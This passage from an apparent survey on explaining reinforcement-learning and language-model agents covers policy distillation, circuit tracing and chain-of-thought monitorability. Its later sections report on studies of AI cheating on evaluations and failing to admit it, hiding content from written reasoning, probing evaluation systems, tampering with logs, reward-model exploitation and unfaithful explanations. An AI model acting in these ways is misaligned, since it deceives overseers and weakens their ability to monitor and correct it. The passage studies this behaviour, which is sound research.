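To find the actual chance of success, a developer can stop the learning, run the robot many times in a simulator and count the successes. In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) had already proposed using simulation to explain actions. A user asks why the agent followed its own policy rather than another. The method creates the alternative policy by adding a bonus to the Q-values of the actions the user has in mind. It then simulates both policies and describes where each would lead in words such as "goal" or "trap".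 The answers depend on the simulator's accuracy, but they would have revealed the risk on the shorter route.

### What people thought of the percentages

In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) recruited 228 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks. They excluded the roughly 20% who finished in under five minutes, which left 183. Each participant saw eight robot actions, two in each of four settings: a grid-like island, the simulated rooms, the sorting arm, and a real Nao robot in a copy of the rooms. After each action, participants read an explanation with either a Q-value or a percentage, chosen at random, and rated its usefulness from 0 to 10.

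The 84 non-experts, who rated their knowledge of machine learning at 0 to 2 out of 10, gave the Q-values an average of 1.94 and the percentages 7.56. The 22 experts, who rated their knowledge at 8 or more, gave the Q-values 7.33 and the percentages 8.36. Half of the explanations answered a "why not?" question by comparing two actions. When the explanations used percentages, non-experts rated these comparisons higher than explanations of a single action (7.88 to 7.25), while experts slightly preferred the single-action explanations (8.58 to 8.15).

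The significance tests compared each set of ratings with 5, the middle of the scale, but did not compare the ratings for Q-values and percentages directly. The gap of 5.6 points among non-experts is far too large to be due to chance, but the gap of one point among 22 experts is less certain. A bare Q-value is also a very weak baseline. Testing the percentages against a plain sentence such as "this door leads towards the table" would have been more informative.

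The trial measured how useful the explanations seemed. Comprehension and trust were left for later. In the Ms. Pac-Man study by Towers and colleagues, people who read a description of the agent's next action were right less often when they felt more confident.

When the Nao robot went left in the trial, one explanation was that the right door had an 89.7% chance of reaching the table and the left door 95.8%. The two routes mirror each other, so their Q-values, 0.621 and 0.744, should be equal after enough training. They probably differed only because the robot had practised one route more. But a participant would reasonably conclude from the percentages that going right was more than twice as likely to fail.

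The percentages also contain errors that no participant could have noticed. The formula gives 89.7% for 0.621, but the 95.8% appears to be the same error as in the preprint. For the sorting arm, participants read that moving right had a Q-value of 0.237 and a 55.1% chance of success, but with R at 3 the formula gives 44.9%. The two percentages add up to 100, so somebody may have forgotten the final subtraction.

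In a follow-up trial, researchers could ask people to predict how many of the robot's next hundred trips will reach the table, then run the trips to check their predictions. Gyevnar and Towers recommend using objective measures like this alongside ratings.

### Later work by the same group

The formula can't handle the grid example from Cruz's slides because negative Q-values have no logarithm. In *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios*, Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter (2022) added a step that first rescales the Q-values so the formula also works for negative and very small ones. They also applied it to a task with no fixed end, where it is less clear what "success" means.

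*Analysis of Explainable Goal-Driven Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous Simulated Environment* (2022) compared the learned success values with the converted Q-values in a car-racing game. The learned values were higher, and the conversion used slightly less computing power. Memory is therefore a fairly weak reason to prefer the conversion formula, at least in that game.

More recently, the group has tried to explain which goals an action serves. *Human Decision-Making Concepts with Goal-Oriented Reasoning for Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sandoval and Cruz, 2025) combines two existing techniques. One tests whether a network responds to a concept the user has supplied. The other, reward decomposition, splits the reward into parts and keeps separate Q-values for each. In a simulated task, the researchers could tell apart agents they had trained with different concepts and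 priorities.

Reward decomposition would help explain the choice between ten safe doors and three risky ones. The left route would score 0.39 for reaching the table and 0 for falling out, while the right route would score 0.73 and −0.08. These numbers still mean little to a visitor, but a developer could truthfully translate them as "the robot accepted a small risk of falling to get there sooner".

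## Explaining a black-box agent through a simpler copy

Stating an action's chance of success explains only that action. To explain a neural network's whole policy, researchers can train a simpler model to imitate it and then read that model, a process called distillation. The simpler model is usually a decision tree or a rule list, which is a series of if-then rules in which the first one that applies gives the action. A copy that is easy to read can still describe the network inaccurately. For example, a copy that does the task better than the network must sometimes act differently from it.

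### Training a tree to imitate an agent

In the game Lunar Lander, an agent has to land a simulated spacecraft softly between two flags. At each moment it receives eight numbers, such as the craft's height, vertical speed and tilt. It can fire the main, left or right engine, or do nothing. To copy a trained network, researchers let it fly many landings and record what it observes and does at each moment.

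A tree-building algorithm called CART then searches for the yes-or-no question that best separates the recorded actions. It measures how mixed a group of records is by the group's Gini impurity:

impurity = sum of p × (1 − p) over all actions

Here p is the share of records with a given action. Suppose there are ten records, five with the main engine firing and five with no engine. The impurity is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The question "Is the craft falling faster than 0.2?" puts all five engine firings and one no-engine record in the "yes" group. That group's impurity is 2 × 5/6 × 1/6 = 0.28. The "no" group contains only one kind of action, so its impurity is zero. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.17. If the best question about height gives an average of 0.48, CART chooses the question about speed. It then splits each group in the same way, and the finished tree predicts the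 most common action in each final group, or leaf.

If CART keeps splitting until every leaf contains a single action, the tree will be large and will reproduce chance patterns in the records. *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2020) therefore grows a full tree and prunes it in stages, producing a series of smaller trees to choose from.

### What a person can read from it

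Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, distilled several game-playing networks. One of their Lunar Lander trees handles a craft with a vertical speed of −0.58 and a rotation rate of −0.05 as follows:

1. Is the vertical speed at most −0.05? Yes.
2. Is the rotation rate at most 0.02? Yes.
3. Is the vertical speed at most −0.1? Yes, so fire the main engine.

A reader can turn this into a sentence ("it fired the main engine because it was falling and not rotating much") and follow the other branches to see what would have changed the action. However, Qian and colleagues shortened the trees in their figures to three questions per decision but tested the full trees, so their scores don't show how well the readable version matches the network.

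Full trees can be very large. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), trees with up to 15 questions per decision contained about 1,800 questions each. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) separately measures how hard it is to trace one decision and how hard it is to read the whole policy. Its proxy for the difficulty of tracing a decision is the time a computer needs to calculate one action, and its proxy for the difficulty of reading the policy is the size of the written-out program.

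Rule lists can be shorter if they don't distinguish between equally good actions. Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, use such ties to reduce the number of rules. For the six-room robot, a rule could be "in room 0, take either door". This would fit the learning robot, which chooses at random, but would leave out the planning robot's habit of always going right.

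A tree also needs inputs that people understand. For Ms. Pac-Man, Qian and colleagues gave their trees 16 numbers that a neural network had computed from the screen. One resulting explanation is that the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 was above 0.81, feature 7 was at most 1.97 and feature 11 was at most 20.08. People can check this rule without being able to tell what feature 13 is. *ProtoX* (Ragodos, Lin and colleagues, 2022) explains agents that work from images by comparing the current screen with typical scenes from the agent's past play. It can explain a jump in Super Mario by showing earlier scenes in which the agent jumped over a pipe or a hole.

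Qian and colleagues also asked 50 people to work out which action a Ms. Pac-Man tree would give. This tests whether people can follow the tree, but not whether the tree matches the network. The participants probably didn't see the new tree, which starts with a question about feature 13. The test gave values only for features 2, 4 and 12, which fit the tree in Qian and Zhao's *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025).

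### When a correction makes the description worse

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, pointed out a conflict between two qualities that researchers had wanted from such copies. He wrote about networks that classify things, where every case has a correct answer. Let f_N(x) be the network's answer for case x, f_R(x) the answer from the extracted rules, and h(x) the correct answer. Then

fidelity = 1 − probability that f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)

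accuracy = 1 − probability that f_R(x) ≠ h(x)

Suppose a network sorts 100 mushrooms into edible and poisonous and gets 10 wrong. Rules extracted from the network match its answers on the 90 it got right and on 6 of the 10 it got wrong. They sort the other 4 correctly. If someone corrects one of the 6 shared mistakes in the rules, the rules become more accurate but describe the network less well.

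| Rules | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| As extracted | 96% | 94% |
| With one shared mistake corrected | 95% | 95% |
| With all shared mistakes corrected | 90% | 100% |
| With all the network's mistakes copied | 100% | 90% |

Zhou concluded that researchers should decide what the rules are for, because only accuracy matters if the rules will replace the network as a readable classifier, and only fidelity matters if they are meant to explain it. In an explanation, being more accurate than the network is a drawback. Someone about to eat a mushroom that the network classified as edible needs to know which poisonous mushrooms it misclassifies, and rules that corrected those errors would hide them.

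The conflict doesn't arise everywhere, though. If the rules misjudge a mushroom that the network got right, correcting them improves both fidelity and accuracy.

### Why agents make this harder

*Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* (Bewley, 2020) extended Zhou's argument to agents. Agents usually have no single correct action in a given situation, so Bewley replaces accuracy with the reward the copy can expect when it acts on its own, although two policies can earn the same reward in very different ways.

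Fidelity is also ambiguous because an agent's actions affect which situations it meets. Suppose the six-room robot always takes the right-hand route and has never practised on the left, where it would never move. A copy goes left from room 0 but makes the correct move in every other room. Both reach the table through three doors and earn the same reward. The copy matches the robot in two of the three rooms the robot visits, which gives a fidelity of 67%. It matches the robot in none of the three rooms the copy itself visits, which gives 0%. For a visitor who cares only about the last door on the right-hand route, the copy's fidelity is 100%.

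A copy that starts on the same route as the original can still diverge from it. If the copy matches the original 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of 100 matching actions in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After a mismatch, the copy may reach a situation the original never encountered, so the records will contain no example to imitate.

An algorithm called DAgger reduces this problem. Researchers run the copy, note the situations it reaches, check what the original would do there, add those examples to the records and train the copy again. Kohler and colleagues made about 40,000 copies of trained networks and found that copies trained with DAgger performed better than copies trained only on the original's situations, both in simple control tasks and with simulated robots. But on the robots and on Atari games, even the best imitation methods produced copies that scored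 lower on average than the originals.

The VIPER algorithm, from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), also gives more weight to situations where a mistake would lose more reward. The weight is the situation's value under the original policy minus the Q-value of the worst action. In the first room after room 0, the six-room robot's best door is worth 0.9 and the exit −1, so the weight is 1.9. In room 0, the weight is 0.81 − 0.73 = 0.08. This weighting makes sense if the aim is to keep the copy from leaving the floor, but it puts very little weight on the choice between the left and right doors in room 0, which is what the visitor asked about.

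The same difficulties arise with language-model agents. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) evaluates simple models that predict such agents' actions. It measures the models' accuracy on a test set and checks whether they can predict new runs by groups of real agents.

Fidelity can also fall when conditions change. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), researchers trained a network to predict Californian house prices, and a simple linear copy of it, using only the middle 80% of homes by income. For the poorest 10%, the copy's fidelity score fell to 0.289. A copy of an agent could fail in the same way when the agent enters unfamiliar surroundings, though the network in this example wasn't an agent.

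### Close copies that perform badly, and loose copies that perform well

Bewley supported the argument with two early experiments. Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) had copied a Mario-playing agent with soft decision trees, which give probabilities at each branch instead of a yes or no. By Bewley's account, the trees' reward levelled off about 30% below the original agent's. Deepening the tree from six levels to seven doubled its size without improving its reward.

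The other experiment was Bewley's own work with Lawry and Richards, in which decision trees copied the drivers of simulated cars. Bewley reports that the largest trees matched more than 99.9% of actions in a test set but crashed about twice as often as medium-sized ones. So a closer copy can drive worse, but the evidence is limited. The drivers were hand-written programs, not trained networks, and one was itself a decision tree with 39 leaves. The other could not be copied with more than about 97.5% accuracy, so the 99.9% figure presumably applies only to the decision-tree driver. For that driver, Bewley and colleagues counted an average of only one or two failures across most tree sizes, so doubling may mean very few extra crashes. They were unsure of the cause but suggested that smaller trees change speed less often and drive more smoothly.

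More recent results show the same mismatch with trained networks. In Lunar Lander, Qian and colleagues copied a network trained with the DQN method. Their decision tree matched 78.0% of its actions but earned only 45.6% of its reward. Their logistic regression copy, which scores each action with a weighted sum of the eight inputs, matched fewer actions, 73.0%, but earned 198.4% of the network's reward. When they copied a network trained with another method, PPO, logistic regression earned 99.1% of the network's reward and the tree earned 81.8%.

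The worst copies used linear regression, which predicts the action's number and rounds it. In Lunar Lander, 1 stands for the left engine, 2 for the main engine and 3 for the right engine. When the choice is between left and right, the model can therefore average 1 and 3 and fire the main engine. The linear regression copy of the DQN agent received −1,471% of the original's reward.

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) also reports that some copies scored higher than their originals and others scored lower. A tree copied from a Lunar Lander network scored 233, compared with the network's 149, while a tree that controlled a simulated running robot scored 5,023, compared with its original's 8,898. The Lunar Lander tree might be a good replacement for the network, but anyone who read it to find out why the network scored only 149 would probably miss some of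 the reasons.

High fidelity can also be easy to achieve. One of the Ms. Pac-Man agents that Qian and colleagues copied took the same action at every step, so every copy matched it perfectly.

### TripleTree: a tree for describing an agent

Bewley and Lawry (2020), in *TRIPLETREE*, designed a tree to describe an agent without replacing it. An ordinary copy predicts only the next action. Each leaf of a TripleTree also predicts the future reward and how the situation is about to change. To choose a question, the algorithm adds up the reductions in impurity for all three predictions:

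quality = θ₁ × (reduction for action) + θ₂ × (reduction for reward) + θ₃ × (reduction for change)

It first divides each reduction by the impurity of the whole dataset, so that all three are on the same scale. The user chooses the weights θ. With weights of 1, 0 and 0, the result is an ordinary copy of the policy. The tree also records how often the agent moves from each leaf to every other leaf.

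Bewley and Lawry first tested it on a car on a straight road with a wall at each end. The car can accelerate by 0.001 in either direction. The tree can produce three kinds of explanation for an action:

- **Factual:** the car accelerated by 0.001 because its position was between 1.1 and 1.32 and its speed between 0.021 and 0.045.
- **Counterfactual:** it would have accelerated by −0.001 if its speed had been at least 0.045.
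- **Temporal:** its action changed from 0.001 to −0.001 because its position had reached 1.48.

They then used 100,000 observations of a high-scoring Lunar Lander agent to build a tree with 450 leaves. The task is symmetrical, but the tree showed that the agent expected more reward when it approached from the left. From the right it took a wider path, sometimes missed the landing zone and had to shuffle along the ground. It also tended to overshoot when correcting a tilt to the right, but not one to the left. This is useful for a developer to know, and nothing in the training of a copy taught only to land well would encourage it to preserve the flaw.

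A TripleTree can mix up two causes, as the café's network did with season and price. If height and speed always change together, the tree may branch on height when the agent is responding to speed. A developer who can run the agent's network could change one input at a time and see whether the action changes. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found a similar problem with using open language models to explain closed ones, because two models can give matching answers while relying on different parts of the input.

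### Rewarding the copy for agreement

Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, object that methods such as VIPER favour reward over fidelity. They add a penalty for disagreement:

score = reward − η × (original's probability of the action − copy's probability of the action)²

A larger η makes agreement more important. The method was tested in StarCraft II, a strategy game, with battles between two teams of three or eight marines. It was also applied to two kinds of model that are harder to read than a small tree: a nearest-neighbour model, which copies the action from the most similar recorded situations, and a support vector machine, which computes boundaries between actions.

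| Copy | Agreement, 3 marines | Wins, 3 marines | Agreement, 8 marines | Wins, 8 marines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, DAgger | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Tree, VIPER | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| Tree, fidelity penalty | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| Nearest neighbour, fidelity penalty | 92.3% | 94.4% | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| Support vector machine, fidelity penalty | 90.3% | 86.2% | 76.9% | 78.8% |

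In the smaller battle, the penalty improved both the tree's agreement and its win rate. In the larger one, VIPER's tree and the support vector machine agreed with the original almost equally often, but the tree won fewer than 1% of its battles and the support vector machine won 79%. We can therefore infer very little from an average agreement rate about whether a copy makes the right decisions at the moments that determine the outcome.

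Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty doesn't reduce reward, because the disagreement shrinks towards zero as the training data grow. The disagreement can shrink this way only if the copy can represent the original policy. With eight marines, their tree still disagreed with the original about a fifth of the time.

### Does one have to choose?

Like Zhou, Bewley sees no sensible compromise between replacing a black box and describing it. Researchers who want a replacement should maximise reward and ignore fidelity, while those who want a description should maximise fidelity and never judge the copy by its reward. Sports-analysis software is likewise not judged by whether it could win a football match.

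The smaller StarCraft battle shows that a method can improve both reward and fidelity, but this doesn't refute Bewley. The earlier trees often disagreed with an original that played well, so many corrections would have improved both. The aims conflict when the original makes a mistake, or when a small tree has room for only some of the original's behaviour. The designer then has to decide what the tree should get right, based on its purpose. Qian and colleagues treat reward as their main measure and fidelity as secondary. That order is sensible for choosing a replacement, but they also present their copies as a way to understand the original networks, and for that purpose fidelity should come first.

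Bewley's advice against testing a description by its reward goes too far. Two identical policies earn the same reward on average, so a large difference shows that the copy has missed something important. The Lunar Lander tree that earned 45.6% of the original's reward can't be a complete account of how the original lands, even though it matched 78% of the actions. Equal rewards are much weaker evidence, since the copy may have earned the same score by acting differently. Researchers can therefore reasonably report both measures, as *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) does for a balancing task, as long as they also state which one they are trying to maximise.

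Researchers who want to replace a black-box agent with a simpler one may not need to copy it. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) train a decision tree directly on the reward and find that it can compete with trees trained to imitate a network. When such a tree controls the agent, the path through it faithfully explains each action. If the network still controls the agent, people should check the tree against the network in the situations they want explained, including those where the network fails.

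## Language-model agents: internals that can be seen but not easily read

A decision tree for a lunar lander can test eight numbers. Suitable tests are much harder to devise for an agent whose input is text of any length, such as a chatbot that books flights. At the core of this agent is a language model. Software sends the model the user's request, carries out any action the model writes (a flight search, say), adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The model chooses the agent's actions, whereas Centaur was a language model that predicted people's choices.

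### Full access without a theory

The developer of this agent would answer the three questions about boxes the same way as for the game player with published weights. The agent's behaviour comes almost entirely from data, and the developer can inspect all the weights but can't read the policy from them.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes what is missing from our understanding of these models using the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of analysis, which are the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery it runs on. Developers understand the machinery of a language model, which is ordinary computer hardware, and they know the sequence of multiplications that turns input into output. They also chose the training objective, which is mainly to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). But they can't predict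 many of the model's abilities from all this, because they don't know what procedure the network has learned.

The weights reproduce every output and are part of the agent's own decision procedure, but they are not a perfect white-box model, because the theory behind them describes how any network of this design computes. That theory would fit a poetry generator equally well, so it can't explain why this agent chose a particular flight. In the yeast model, by contrast, theory gave the parameter K a meaning before anyone fitted it.

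Greif makes a related argument about computer models in general in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*. A traditional modeller chooses parts because they resemble something in the world, but a computer's basic operations don't resemble anything, since the same few operations can serve almost any purpose. A developer reading the weights is therefore in the same position as the engineer who had to follow a program with scrambled names.

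### Tracing an answer through the network

Researchers can try to supply the missing meanings afterwards. The obvious place to start is the network's individual nodes, or neurons, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method at the AI company Anthropic that replaces neurons with units that are easier to label. It works in six steps:

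1. Train a replacement for the parts of the network that process information at each token. The replacement consists of features, units that are mostly inactive. Training minimises the error in reproducing the original parts' output, plus a penalty for active features.
2. Label a feature by reading texts in which it is active. One that responds to passages about Texas gets the label "Texas".
3. Adapt the replacement to a single prompt. The researchers add correction terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce, and copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens.
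4. Calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones. A contribution is the feature's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection. For example, an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.4 would add 0.8 to the later feature's input.
5. Remove the features and connections that matter least, and group similar features. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from prompt to output.
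6. Change the corresponding activity in the original network and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, using 30 million features. When given the beginning of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". It might have memorised the link between the two cities or worked out the state first.

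The graph showed both. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to favour "Austin", but the "Dallas" features also favoured "Austin" directly. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" activity with "California" activity, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". A developer can therefore say that the model answered "Austin" partly because it had identified the state as Texas. The prompt never mentions Texas, so nobody could have confirmed this step from the input and output alone.

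The method can also help with "what for?" questions. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One such flaw was giving higher scores to poems followed by an extra rhyme about the poem. Suppressing features related to these flaws reduced the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%, which is much better evidence of a hidden aim than the poem itself.

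### How much the tracing misses

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their attribution graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published cases from these successes, and even in those cases the graphs captured only a small part of what the network was doing.

The replacement is also an imperfect copy. In a smaller test network with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. This test left out tokens that the original predicted with at least 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher. After step 3 the match is exact, but the correction terms make up any difference, so the match is little evidence that the features are right. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that these terms are specific to one input. The corrected copy is therefore only guaranteed to match the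 original on that input, and a question about Oakland needs a new graph.

The graph also copies the attention patterns, so it shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the network moved it. That reason could be what a user wants to know, for example why an agent reading search results picked up one flight's details and ignored another's.

Even a readable graph can leave the reason for a model's answer unclear. In one medical example, the model suggested asking a tired, breathless patient about chest pain. The question helps distinguish heart failure from a blocked artery, and the graph contained features for both conditions. But Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses or merely associating chest pain with heart trouble.

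The graphs are also large. Removing minor parts typically cuts the number of items in a graph by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explains, but hundreds of items and tens of thousands of connections can remain. Each graph explains only one token, and a booking agent may write thousands of tokens before it pays for a ticket. *ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping of features and describes the groups in plain language, which should save a lot of work. Somebody still has to check the descriptions, since a feature can have a misleading name, as the coffee agent's belief about Ann did.

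### What the agent writes about its reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone with access to this text can read it without special tools. The text can also be part of the mechanism that produces the answer, because each token the model writes becomes input for the next one. An explanation the model gives after acting can't have influenced the action.

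Lindsey and colleagues found a simple example of an unfaithful explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. When they asked how, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the graph showed that one set of features estimated that the sum was near 92, while another used the final digits 6 and 9 to work out that it ended in 5. Together these gave 95. The researchers suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition through different processes, with explanations imitating those in its training data.

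Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can also mislead. In another case, the model already had a target answer and worked backwards, inventing an intermediate result that would lead to it. A reader would have thought the model had calculated the answer.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility, coverage and faithfulness. Reasoning is legible if a person can follow it, and it has good coverage if it includes all the reasoning the model needed for its answer. Reasoning with both properties can still be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. The school method for 36 + 59 is legible and includes every step a reader would need, but the model didn't use it.

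The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether agents disclose that they have cheated. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), AISI ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks. Cheating meant breaking a stated rule or taking a shortcut that the task didn't allow, such as looking up the answer online. All five models cheated. When researchers asked about it afterwards, the models both named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

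This is a demanding standard, because a model that described its shortcut but didn't identify it as wrong would fail. But the question was only what the model had done, which should be easier to answer than why. The chains of thought didn't supply the missing information. Some models wrote almost nothing at the step where they cheated, and others discussed whether an action was cheating and then did it anyway.

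Still, written reasoning is often informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring it can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Researchers can also check written reasoning by tracing the network's computation. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) does this for selected sentences to find places where the text and the computation don't match.

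### Hard problems without visible reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025) warned that readable reasoning might not last, because it could depend on how developers went on to train their models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for AISI that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents were weakening, some faster than expected.

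One of these properties is that models need to write their reasoning down to solve hard problems. AISI had models answer maths problems without writing out their working, and measured each problem's difficulty by how long a strong student in maths competitions would take. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got beyond about 6. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a separate test on a wider range of tasks, with an estimate of roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The same group had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

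AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test shows how well models can do this when told to, but not how often they do it in normal use.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) investigated the causes, looking at the same two abilities. It found that models got better at solving problems without written reasoning as their perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so a perplexity of 2 is like choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lowering it is a central aim of initial training, so ordinary progress tends to make written reasoning less necessary. Some changes to the network's design had the same effect.

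Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over what its written reasoning shows. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found that this control was surprisingly poor and decreased with further training, so the effect probably depends on the details of the training. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve.

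This matters for explanation as well as for catching misbehaviour. If a model can only solve a problem by writing out the steps, the steps must contribute to the answer, and a reader can see part of how the model reached it. If the model could have solved the problem without writing them, they may or may not have influenced the answer. A developer can investigate by changing a step partway through and letting the model continue. If the answer stays the same whatever the change, the written steps probably didn't produce it.

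### What someone outside can be told

Most users can't trace features or edit a model's reasoning. Suppose a woman asks a travel company's agent for a cheap flight to Lisbon. The agent finds three, at £120, £140 and £180, and books the one at £140. It explains that this flight arrives at a more convenient time. The company's instructions, which she can't see, also name that flight's airline as a partner.

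The company can test the explanation without examining the network's internals. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the company could run the same request 50 times with the partner instruction and 50 times without it. If the agent picks the £140 flight 44 times with the instruction and 9 times without, the instruction made a large difference and the stated reason was at best incomplete. The company could then truthfully tell her, "In tests, the agent usually chose this airline when we told it about our partnership, and rarely when we didn't."

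That explanation gives her the functional understanding she needs, though it doesn't describe the mechanism. It is more dependable than the café owner's estimate of how a customer would react to a discount, because the company runs the agent itself, not a model of it. Without the company's help, she can only vary her own request, such as by asking for the cheapest flight regardless of airline. She would learn how to get a better result next time, but she might never discover the partnership.

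Developers could also tell users how far to trust the written reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) divides successful monitoring into five successive conditions and proposes an indicator for each, so that the first condition to fail shows where monitoring broke down. These indicators would describe a model in general, though, and couldn't confirm the reason for a particular booking.

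A log of the agent's searches and payments is better evidence of what it did than its own account. In one AISI test that a setup error had made impossible to solve, an agent ran code on an outside service and tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems. A security alert revealed the attempt. Logs need protection too, because some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own records, according to a company report relayed by 凤凰网科技. The agents' written reasoning remained transparent in those cases, which is a reason to keep it along with the logs.

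### Whether the surrounding software makes the agent grey

The software around a language model can contain explicit rules. Suppose the travel company's program requires the agent to search, compare and then pay, and blocks any payment above £200 until the user approves it. If the agent stops before buying a £230 ticket, the company can cite the rule as an exact and faithful explanation. The rule holds whatever the model writes, just as the balance equations in the yeast model hold whatever growth rate the network estimates. "Grey box" is a reasonable name for the whole agent, because its designers fixed part of the decision procedure and the model learned the rest from data.

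A written plan doesn't have this effect if the language model writes the steps itself and the software only feeds them back as text, because the model can still skip a step or do something else. Such an agent is still a black box, although the plan is a useful record. A developer can find out which kind of plan an agent has by checking what happens when the model's output departs from it.

Even in the grey-box version, the rules explain only the choices they constrain. All three flights to Lisbon cost less than £200, so the payment limit doesn't explain why the agent chose the one at £140.

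## Grey-box models: theory and data in one model

The travel agent's payment limit and its language model do separate jobs, so it is clear which of them explains a blocked payment. In many grey-box models, theory and data shape the same choice, and it is harder to tell which of them explains it. Modellers combine the two in several ways:

| What theory does | What data supply | What people can explain | What is hard to explain |
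|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the model's parts and their connections | The formula inside each part | What each part is for and what information it can use | The formulas, unless someone plots or probes them |
| Generates practice examples for a network | Later adjustments to the whole network | How the network's answers differ from the theory's | How the network computes its answers |
| Limits which programs a search may accept | The choice of program and its parameters | The program, line by line | Why this program is right and not another that fits as well |
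| Supplies rules that act alongside a network | The network, and often the weights on the rules | Actions that come mainly from the rules | Actions that come mainly from the network |

Most of the examples below come from psychology, but engineers use grey-box models too. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) reviews models of drivers that build theories of attention, risk perception and vehicle physics into learned components.

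### Replacing a theory one part at a time

In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) used hybrid models to find out what was wrong with a standard theory of learning. Participants chose among four pictures 150 times in a row, and each choice earned between 1 and 100 points. Each picture's average reward drifted from trial to trial, so a picture that earned many points early on could be a poor choice later. The dataset covers 862 people and 617,871 trials.

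The standard theory is Q-learning, which the six-room robot also used. The researchers compared 48 versions and kept the one that predicted people best. It updates the value of the chosen picture like this:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward − old Q) + b

Here α is the learning rate and b is a constant shift. This rule leaves out the robot's term for future rewards because a choice in this task doesn't affect which choices come next. The model also makes Q-values fade towards a starting value, and it gives the most recent choice a bonus or a penalty, which represents a habit of repeating or switching. A softmax rule then turns the totals into probabilities. The model has six parameters.

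Eckstein and colleagues fitted the model to 690 participants and tested it on 86 others. It predicted 60.6% of their choices, compared with 25% for guessing. A recurrent neural network, which carries a set of numbers from one trial to the next as a memory, predicted 68.3%. People's choices evidently contained a pattern that the theory did not include.

To find it, the researchers built hybrids that kept some of the theory's restrictions and dropped others. The first kept the separate parts for reward and habit but put a small network in each. The reward network received only the latest reward and the old Q-value, and could learn any formula of these two numbers.

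| Model | What it uses to value the chosen picture | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built Q-learning | Latest reward and old Q-value, in a fixed formula | 60.6% |
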